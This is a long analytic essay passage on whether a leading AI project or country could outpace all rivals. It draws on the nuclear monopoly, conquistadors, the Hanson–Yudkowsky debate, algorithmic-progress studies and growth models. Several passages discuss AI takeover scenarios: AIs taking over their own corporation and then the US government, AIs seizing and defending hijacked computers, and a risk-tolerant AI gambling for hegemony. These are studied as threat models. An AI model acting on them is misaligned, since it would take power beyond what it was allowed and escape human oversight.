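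The length of a lead depends on which milestone one picks. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable two-stage bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States. The American who flew in May 1961 did not go into orbit, and the first American to orbit flew ten months after the first Soviet. For AI, the relevant milestone would be when a system's own work begins to drive most of its improvement, which may be hard to recognise even from inside the project.

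The leader also changed from race to race. The Soviet Union was first with a long-range missile, but the United States already had hydrogen bombs and aircraft to carry them. A lead in one technology gave neither country control over the other.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The longest lead in the nuclear arms race is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that a lead in a powerful technology brings domination. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, each of which could destroy a city. It also had the world's largest economy and had just won a war.

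| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

The American figures are the government's declassified counts, and the Soviet ones are estimates. The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. Each took a team of specialists about two days to assemble, and in 1948 the air force had only about thirty aircraft modified to drop them.

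The United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. America would destroy its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group said the Soviets refused because other countries could outvote the communist states in the UN.

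Others wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The US government adopted neither idea, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

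Even if the United States had been willing to use its bombs, they might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently survived a war that killed roughly 27 million of its people. The American nuclear monopoly also failed to deter Stalin from starting a blockade of West Berlin in June 1948 that lasted almost eleven months.

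American officials overestimated how long their atomic monopoly would last. Groves expected it to last up to twenty years, and in mid-1949 the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had obtained the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The Soviet Union still took four years to build it because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Theft may shorten a lead much less when the follower also lacks the equipment to use what it stole.

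The United States was probably better able to defeat the Soviet Union in 1950, when it had 299 atomic bombs and the Soviets had five, than in 1946, when it had nine and the Soviets had none. Having enough bombs mattered more than being the only country with them. An AI developer could face the same problem if it had the first very capable system but not enough chips to run many copies.

American restraint may be a poor guide to what an AI would do. One participant in the KatjaGrace discussion suggested that the United States would have refused a gamble with equal chances of world hegemony and destruction, while an AI that was not averse to risk might accept it. Bostrom also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage. These arguments weaken the precedent as evidence about motives, but even an actor more willing to take risks would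 have been limited by the supply of plutonium in 1946.

### Kokotajlo's argument from a slow takeoff

Bostrom's comparison suggests that a slow takeoff would leave several projects in the race. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

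Kokotajlo guessed that if Germany in 1939 were transported back to 1910, it would outrank the entire world of that year by about 400 Elo points. In chess, which uses Elo ratings, a player rated 400 points above another should win about 90% of the time. He cited warships and fighter planes, because a new generation could often defeat any number of the old. He concluded that on several occasions in the past 300 years, a state thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.

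If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it takes 0.3 to 3 years. Technology companies often have leads of about that length. A project that starts a takeoff a year ahead and stays a year ahead would therefore gain an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 years of industrial-era progress.

The project would also have to keep its lead for several years. Kokotajlo described a simple model in which projects discover ideas and either publish them for everyone or hoard them for their own use. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use more ideas than any rival, even if its rivals together discover far more. He expected leaks and spying to become only a little faster, because they still depend on people and institutions, and he pointed out that the Soviet Union, despite its spies, took four years to match the American atomic bomb. He also thought investors or governments could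 fund a secretive project for years, as Google's parent company had done with the AI laboratory DeepMind.

His historical comparison gives the leader a lot of physical resources. Germany in 1939 would bring its factories, mines and army back to 1910, whereas an AI company would have advanced software in a world of ordinary factories owned mostly by other people. His illustration also contains an arithmetic error. He wrote that a six-month lead would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, it would equal 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

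### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* identified a more serious error. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the followers lack, and the followers gain 100 new ideas a year. The leader is then one year ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast, the followers gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader needs 900 more ideas that the followers lack.

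Whether a leading project can keep its lead depends on how much of its progress comes from its own ideas. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project relies only on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks dramatically. He wrote that for a leader this reliant on public research, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

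In the repaired version of the argument, the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage still shrinks as progress speeds up, and leads of 0.3 to 3 years are still common. It is unclear whether a project can keep such a lead. A leader that hoards its ideas can attract talent and investment, gather more data from users and lobby for rules that hinder its competitors. But it also loses sales and suffers leaks, and in this version it must also overcome the automatic shrinking of its lead. Kokotajlo thought the factors in the leader's favour would have to be very strong.

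He told a commenter that the corrected argument leads "to something close to the opposite conclusion", because the shrinking makes a decisive strategic advantage unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff. He still thought such an advantage more likely than in earlier transitions, since leaks and spying would probably speed up less than AI research. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one corporation to gain that advantage. He imagined the corporation gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than fighting it, probably after its own AIs had taken over the corporation.

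Hanson's growth modes left open whether a lead lasts as long in calendar time when growth speeds up. The correction partly answers this by showing that a lead consisting of a fixed stock of secrets gets shorter. To benefit from the speed-up, a project must also produce secrets faster or rely on delays that do not shrink.

### Failed bids

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked convenient cases, since people remember Cortés because he won. He had chosen Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that similar stories would turn up elsewhere at the time, and then found Albuquerque. Three such conquerors from one small region in a few decades seemed to him too many to be explained by luck. Asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

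Several European expeditions failed in the first half of the sixteenth century. In 1517, Maya warriors killed about half of the roughly 100 men Francisco Hernández de Córdoba led to Yucatán. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. They conquered nothing, and he and about half of his men died. In 1521 and 1522, Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships near Guangzhou.

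These men had much the same weapons as Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque. But Narváez and de Soto found no empire with a capital to seize and an emperor to hold hostage, and the Portuguese in China faced a state too strong for them. Centralised empires with resentful subjects may have been unusually easy for a small force to capture. To estimate the odds of success fairly, one would need a list of every expedition, including those that turned back, and nobody in this debate has compiled one.

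A table of gaps between leaders and runners-up in technology races has the same problem, because it leaves out races that the runner-up abandoned. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union gave up without sending anyone there. The United States never lost that lead, but it gained prestige from it and no power to command other countries.

Leaving out failed attempts weakens the claim that takeovers are likely more than the claim that they are possible. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 64% chance that at least one of twenty succeeded. A world with many capable AI projects could therefore be at considerable risk even if almost every attempt to take control failed.

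## Whether one team's design could outpace everyone else's

In a local takeoff, the first mover would be a team or company whose project grows strong by improving its own design. The project could start with no allies, unlike Cortés and Pizarro, who grew strong by recruiting armies that other people had raised. Whether this is possible depends largely on what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights could start runaway improvement inside one project. Hanson thinks intelligence consists of thousands of useful parts, too many for one project to improve faster than the rest of the world.

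### A designer that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the observation that evolution and human culture improved their designs while the designer barely changed. Farming and science did not let people give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms, but an AI could make comparable changes to itself. If it finds a better way of searching for designs, it can install that method in itself and use it to search for an even better one. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, removes a limit that held for all earlier progress.

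Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how much improvement the AI gets from each round. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

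Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. For example, if an AI's return is the natural logarithm of the total work it has invested, 1,000 units of work return 6.908 units, and reinvesting those returns 6.915. Later returns hardly change. In a "combustion", each unit reinvested returns slightly more than one unit, as seems to happen in the world economy, and AIs gradually speed up growth without any single one mattering much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "explosion", the AI gets large returns quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computer time, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

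Yudkowsky asked about *k* both for a single AI and for a worldwide population of AIs. High returns would support Good's explosion in either case, but a single winner would emerge only if one system reached them well before the others.

### What separated humans from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Our brains are roughly four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but he thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. He reasoned that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so evolution would have produced humans much sooner if a bigger brain had been enough. Later improvements also don't seem to have become drastically harder, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this comparison is very oversimplified,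 but thought a fuller analysis led to about the same conclusion.

The argument from brain size has a gap, because limited food could have kept brains small even if larger ones would have been very useful. Large brains need a lot of food, and a big ape may already have to spend more than eight hours a day finding and eating it.

Hanson also reads the research on human uniqueness differently. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said it points to several modest brain improvements that made language and culture possible, with no clear break in architecture. If he is right, humans pulled ahead because they could pool what they learned, which is a poor precedent for a project that works in isolation. He said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

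### Hanson's blacksmith

Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. Evolution gave people brains full of well-honed modules, and programmers have slowly built up libraries of software modules. A system that innovates well in every field would probably need thousands of good modules. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw one reasonable choice of architecture, the overall plan of a system, work hugely better than another. Getting the details right mattered more, and many good ideas had to wait for cheaper hardware.

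In reply to Bostrom's book, Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves coal and iron. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop and then threatening the town with it. But industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in different places. Hanson thinks it is equally mistaken to expect one project to invent superintelligence.

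His central claim is that a project must innovate faster than everyone else combined to overtake them. Suppose a project does 1% of the world's AI research, keeps its own results secret and reads everything its rivals publish. For every 99 ideas its rivals can use, it can use 100, an advantage of about 1%. To have twice as many new ideas to use as its rivals, it would have to produce as many as all of them combined. Its researchers would have to become 99 times as productive while everyone else's productivity stayed the same.

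Self-improvement might raise productivity that much, but Hanson objects that it would also work outside the project. If better software makes it easier to write software, every firm with good software benefits. A project can keep its improvements from rivals by hiding them, but it then gives up revenue that could pay for its growth. Yudkowsky's threshold might answer this objection, because a rival just below it would gain far less from the same feedback. The dispute is then about how large an improvement one team can make before others match it.

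### Engelbart's tools

Hanson chose the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as an example of someone who had tried something like UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

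Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software. Most tools need a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He noted that tools that improve other tools are common, but that the mutual improvement usually runs out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts of improvement have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

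Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his loop was too weak, since a mouse helps a programmer work faster but leaves the programmer's brain as it was. That distinction is fair, so Engelbart is weak evidence about a system that can improve its own thinking. He also demonstrated his inventions in public, so his case does not test what a secretive team could do. It does show that someone can foresee a technology without being able to build all of it.

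### What widens the gap between competitors

Hanson then asked, more generally, what determines how far the best firm beats the rest when several are developing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The table leaves out leaks, shared standards and trade between competitors, which he expected to narrow the gap.

| Factor | Suggested by | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Hanson | Widens it |
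| Cumulative advantage: past wins make the next win easier | Hanson | Widens it |
| A valuable resource that is cheap to seize and defend | Hanson | Widens it |
| More effort before anyone compares results | Hanson | Widens it |
| Lumpy design: quality depends on a few crucial choices | Hanson | Widens it |
| Laws that prevent sharing | Hanson | Widen it |
| Antitrust action | Hanson | Narrows it |
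| Separate niches, so that every competitor can survive | Hanson | Narrow it |
| Very different designs | Yudkowsky | Widen it |
| Recursivity: output quickly becomes input | Yudkowsky | Widens it |
| Shared values, or binding deals to split the proceeds | Yudkowsky | Narrow it |
| Exclusive resources, such as computers one AI has taken over | Yudkowsky | Widen it |

When more teams compete, the best is usually closer to the second best but further ahead of the average. With ten AI companies instead of two, the leader could therefore have a smaller lead over its closest rival but a larger lead over most of the world.

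Yudkowsky also paid close attention to cumulative advantage, but Hanson did not see why AIs would have more of it than human teams with good tools. Yudkowsky's point about exclusive resources is easier to accept. Two projects can use the same algorithm at once, but they can't both have full use of the same computer. An AI that took over poorly defended machines across the internet could then defend them against other AIs, so the hardware may not spread freely even if the designs do.

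### The exception for brain emulations

Hanson allowed that one route to AI, brain emulation, could bring a sudden jump. An emulation is a scan of a human brain detailed enough to run as software. One that almost works is not very useful, so a project might have little to show until it succeeds and gains most of the abilities of a human brain in one step. This fits his view of intelligence, because the project would copy thousands of existing modules rather than invent them.

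Today's large language models also take in a great deal of human knowledge, because developers train them on human writing. But early versions were useful long before they matched people, so companies could sell each generation and rivals could see what was coming. By Hanson's reasoning, this makes one team less likely to jump suddenly ahead than it would be with emulations.

### How lumpy is research?

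Progress is lumpy when much of it comes in a few large advances. Hanson (2018), in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, called unusual lumpiness in AI the main reason he could see to expect a local takeoff, since a team that made a large advance might jump far ahead. He proposed checking whether a few papers collect an unusually large share of the field's citations, as they should if AI research is unusually lumpy. In most disciplines, citations have the same distribution once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields, but he did not run the test.

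Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. Hanson conceded that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, the curve would look the same however large the top advances were. Citation counts also leave out any breakthrough that a project keeps secret.

A commenter gave the atomic bomb as an example. Its builders made many small improvements that produced no explosive yield individually but 22 kilotons together. Steady progress can produce a sudden result when nothing works until the last part is in place. Hanson made an exception for emulations for the same reason, so he can't reject the argument in principle. He can only say that most AI systems are useful before they are complete.

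Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, as evidence for his side. The program became stronger at Go than its predecessors without studying any human games, so it didn't need the knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should barely change an estimate of how common such events are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. His point about frequency is reasonable, but a local takeoff would need only one sufficiently large advance.

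### One large step and many small ones

More direct evidence comes from studies of how efficiently developers train language models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models, replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most of the modern components cut computation by less than a factor of two.

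The transformer architecture lets a model relate all the words in a passage to each other at once, while the earlier LSTM networks worked through text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023.

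| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares use logarithms, because the savings multiply. Altogether they come to about 3,400-fold, which leaves a gap of about 6.5-fold to Ho's estimate.

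If these figures are roughly right, Hanson was wrong that architecture rarely makes a huge difference. But the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent far less time tuning LSTMs at different sizes than tuning transformers, and better tuning might shrink the gap.

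Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which may matter more than most changes to the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from changes to models between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the more recent OLMo-2 with the gains from better public datasets over the same years. They found that better data contributed more. Models of GPT-2's generation learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, about 9 billion word fragments. By 2025, developers could filter the whole web with software that predicts which text will improve a model. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude from this that the work on models was much less important.

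GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both transformers, so this comparison starts after the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. The two results are consistent if one big architectural step in 2017 was followed by many smaller ones and a lot of work on data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reaches a similar view, but warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold.

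*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of the smaller steps. The original transformer needed too much memory to handle long documents efficiently. In 2019, Google researchers published a variant that used less memory but performed worse. Two later variants, one from Google researchers followed by one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recovered most of the lost performance.

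### Why a breakthrough can leave its inventor

The transformer was a single advance large enough that it could have put one team far ahead, but the Google researchers who invented it published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The next largest saving in the table also spread through publication. OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing computation between model size and data in 2020, and DeepMind published a better one in 2022.

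A company could keep its next breakthrough secret, but it would first have to recognise it. The transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models, so a team with few computers might have dismissed it as a modest improvement. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. If the same is true of the next big insight, a large company is more likely to benefit from it than a small team with few computers.

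Hanson (2023) wrote in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. If, for illustration, each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000. But a reader pointed out that the first two are probably related, since a system that can improve itself would also progress quickly. If those two always came together, the chance would rise to one in 100, since secrecy would still be a separate requirement.

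### Do leading companies have a secret sauce?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for private advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of computation on a model's test score from the effects of its release date and developer. Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much computation to get the same results as Nvidia or Microsoft, the two most efficient developers.

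But among the best models, computation explained 80–90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much computation as the top model at the start, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Private techniques mattered more for making small, cheap models. Efficiency also varied about 40-fold between models from the same company, so efficient developers do not seem to have a method that works every time.

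The study is less informative about the companies most likely to lead an intelligence explosion. OpenAI, for example, appears to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the possibility that it has no advantage. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. Some of the computation figures for these companies' models are guesses by outsiders. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

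The study also doesn't cover a company whose AIs do most of its research, which might find private improvements much faster. But up to early 2025, a developer that wanted the best model mainly needed more chips.

### The argument for a simple core

Past progress with language models would be a poor guide if a very different kind of AI replaced them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects this to happen. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent and that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". As evidence that one exists, he cites the human cortex, which consists largely of one repeating structure and grows from instructions that fit in a small genome. Humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets with the same brain design.

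This is a good answer to Hanson's argument about modules. A system may need thousands of skills, but it could learn them after it is built, as people do, so its designers would not have to engineer each one. Hanson can still reply that people learn most of their skills from a civilisation that took thousands of years to accumulate them.

Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could be trained on something like a single gaming graphics card. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years. He therefore expects a sharp local takeoff even without recursive self-improvement.

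The low cost would also help rivals. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system once the method is known, and he says the researchers most likely to find it publish their work openly. To win alone, a team would have to finish before its rivals caught up. A team of 30 would take a year to do 30 person-years of work, and a rival could do a lot in that time. The same team could do one person-year of work in only twelve days.

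Byrnes considers the objection that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would probably have found it already. He concedes that people rarely overlook a breakthrough for years when the technology could be very profitable, but he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. His main answer is that the cortex works even though nobody yet understands how. He also expects that no language model will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, so one that did would be strong evidence against his view.

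### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion at all. If he is right, no team could use one to outpace the others. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he cites one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims of such extreme growth need very strong evidence.

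He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more money and people into the work.

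Bottlenecks could also slow an AI down. If a program can speed up only the tasks that take nine-tenths of its running time, it can never run more than ten times as fast. New hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and one slow step can delay everything else.

Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, among other measures. This is his weakest argument, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. In chess, for example, every additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

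The best reply to the fishing argument is that research capacity may grow faster than research gets harder. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity. Suppose that each time an AI's ability doubles, it does research twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, all the later ones, however many there are, fit into the next three years. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research, each takes 1.5 times as long as the previous one, and progress slows.

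Thorstad's own chip figures are closer to the first case. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. AI researchers whose output doubled each time transistor counts did would have far exceeded that 14%. In practice, twice as many researchers rarely make twice as many discoveries, because some of them duplicate each other's work, and chip designers also need factories to make and test their chips. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against a fast explosion than the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

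Training data could be a bottleneck, because developers might need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would slow an explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. The delay could still prevent a single winner by giving rivals time to catch up. Rivals can often copy what the leader has already found, while the leader has to look for harder ideas.

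### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about several things that have since become clearer.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky was right |
| Would brain emulations come before other AI? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Yudkowsky was right |
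| Would improvements spread easily between AI systems? | Yes, as designs converged | No | Hanson was right |
| Would advanced AI need vast computing power? | Yes | Not with the right algorithms | Hanson was closer |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had accumulated? | Yes | Much less, with a good design | Hanson for language models, Yudkowsky for Go |
| Would progress come from a few big insights? | Mostly from many small ones | Yes, perhaps about ten | Mixed |

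The third question bears most directly on whether one team could get far ahead. Most developers adopted the transformer, so a better version of it can help with text, speech and images at many companies. Yudkowsky had instead expected AI systems to differ so much that an improvement to one would be hard to transfer to another. What a model has learned is harder to transfer than its design. Developers usually train a new model from scratch rather than merge it with a rival's, although they can train it on a rival's outputs.

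Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, given a far better design than anyone knew how to build. Because of that condition, the data centres of the 2020s don't strictly refute him. But anyone who relied on his estimate would have been badly surprised by how much progress came from using more chips. A team that needs a data centre also finds it harder to grow quickly in secret.

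Hanson's worst forecast was in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. That looks much too long now that the leading AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. He also expected general ability to require far more separate engineering than it did. A single transformer can write, translate and program. Yudkowsky's view of intelligence fits this better, although he did not clearly predict in the debate that such a simple design would do so many things.

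Hanson was therefore more accurate about how AI techniques would spread, and Yudkowsky was more accurate about which kind of AI would succeed. But these techniques spread partly because companies chose to publish them. A company that expected its next discovery to start an intelligence explosion would have a much stronger reason to keep it secret than Google had in 2017.

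## Growth models of a leader pulling ahead

A country could also pull far ahead without any secret technique. If economies grow faster as they get larger, a country that starts a little larger than its rivals can end up producing almost everything. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson asks whether advanced AI could bring this about. His first mover is a country or trading bloc, though an appendix considers a single company. He considers only the economics, leaving out military intervention.

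### Steady growth and accelerating growth

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size stays the same however long they grow. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both grow 3% a year, both will double in about 23 years, and the American economy will still be about eight times as large.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work through robots. Today a country can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers. With AGI it could build them, and they would produce more output, which would pay for more of them. He illustrates the result with a hyperbolic equation:

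*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose *k* is 0.1 per year and world output starts at 1. The leader produces 0.6, and all other countries trade with each other as a single bloc that produces 0.4.

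| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's growth rate (per year) | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 15% | 69% |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 60 | 1.18 | 600% | 98% |

Most of the change comes in the last two years. The other countries follow exactly the same path as the leader, always eight years and four months behind, but that lag amounts to more and more output as growth speeds up.

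The leader's output would become infinite after 16 years and eight months, which is impossible, but the argument doesn't depend on that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a formula that never reaches infinity, *e*^(*t*²). On that curve, a leader one unit of time ahead is about 20 times as large as its follower when the follower reaches *t* = 1, and about 150 times as large when the follower reaches *t* = 2.

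### Half of world output

Trade is the first difficulty Davidson considers. If the United States and Britain trade freely, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. In the equation above, an isolated country that starts with 0.25 against a bloc with 0.75 falls to about 1% of world output after 13 years.

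A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It could then stop trading and still grow faster than the rest of the world, so it could demand favourable terms by threatening to stop. A country with a quarter of world output would not have this leverage.

Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. He uses Britain's eightfold gain in its share as a guide. The United States now has 25% of world output, and multiplying that by eight would give an impossible 200%, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's instead. The ratio rises from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total, which he rounds to 70%. The same calculation raises China's share from 20% to 67%.

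But most of Britain's gain came before the industrial revolution, and a fairer figure for the revolution itself is between 1.7-fold and 3.1-fold. Multiplying the American odds by those numbers gives 36% to 51%. On this evidence, the United States would barely pass 50%, and only at the top of the range.

A bloc of countries could start closer to the threshold. Davidson says the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half without Australia. He leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, which would add a little.

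### Suppliers, copying and break-ups

No country makes everything it needs to grow. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country cut off from them would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a leader could accept a temporary loss. If trade stopped and every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. An economy that doubles every year, or even every week, would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

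This reply assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and falls to a third of its former level, while the other countries fall only to half of theirs. Each side then produces 20% of the original world output, and the leader has lost its majority. A leader that depends more on foreigners than they depend on it must start with well over half of world output to keep its majority after a break.

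Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly by adopting existing technology. A government could try to stop this, but foreigners can reverse-engineer physical products and train their own AI on the outputs of a system they rent.

The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI might direct workers at a German factory to build robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. Such deals make both companies richer, but other German companies also learn how the technology works, and the American seller has little reason to care.

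For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would therefore have to ban many sales that make Americans richer. Davidson doubts that it would do this in normal circumstances. He can imagine such bans if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

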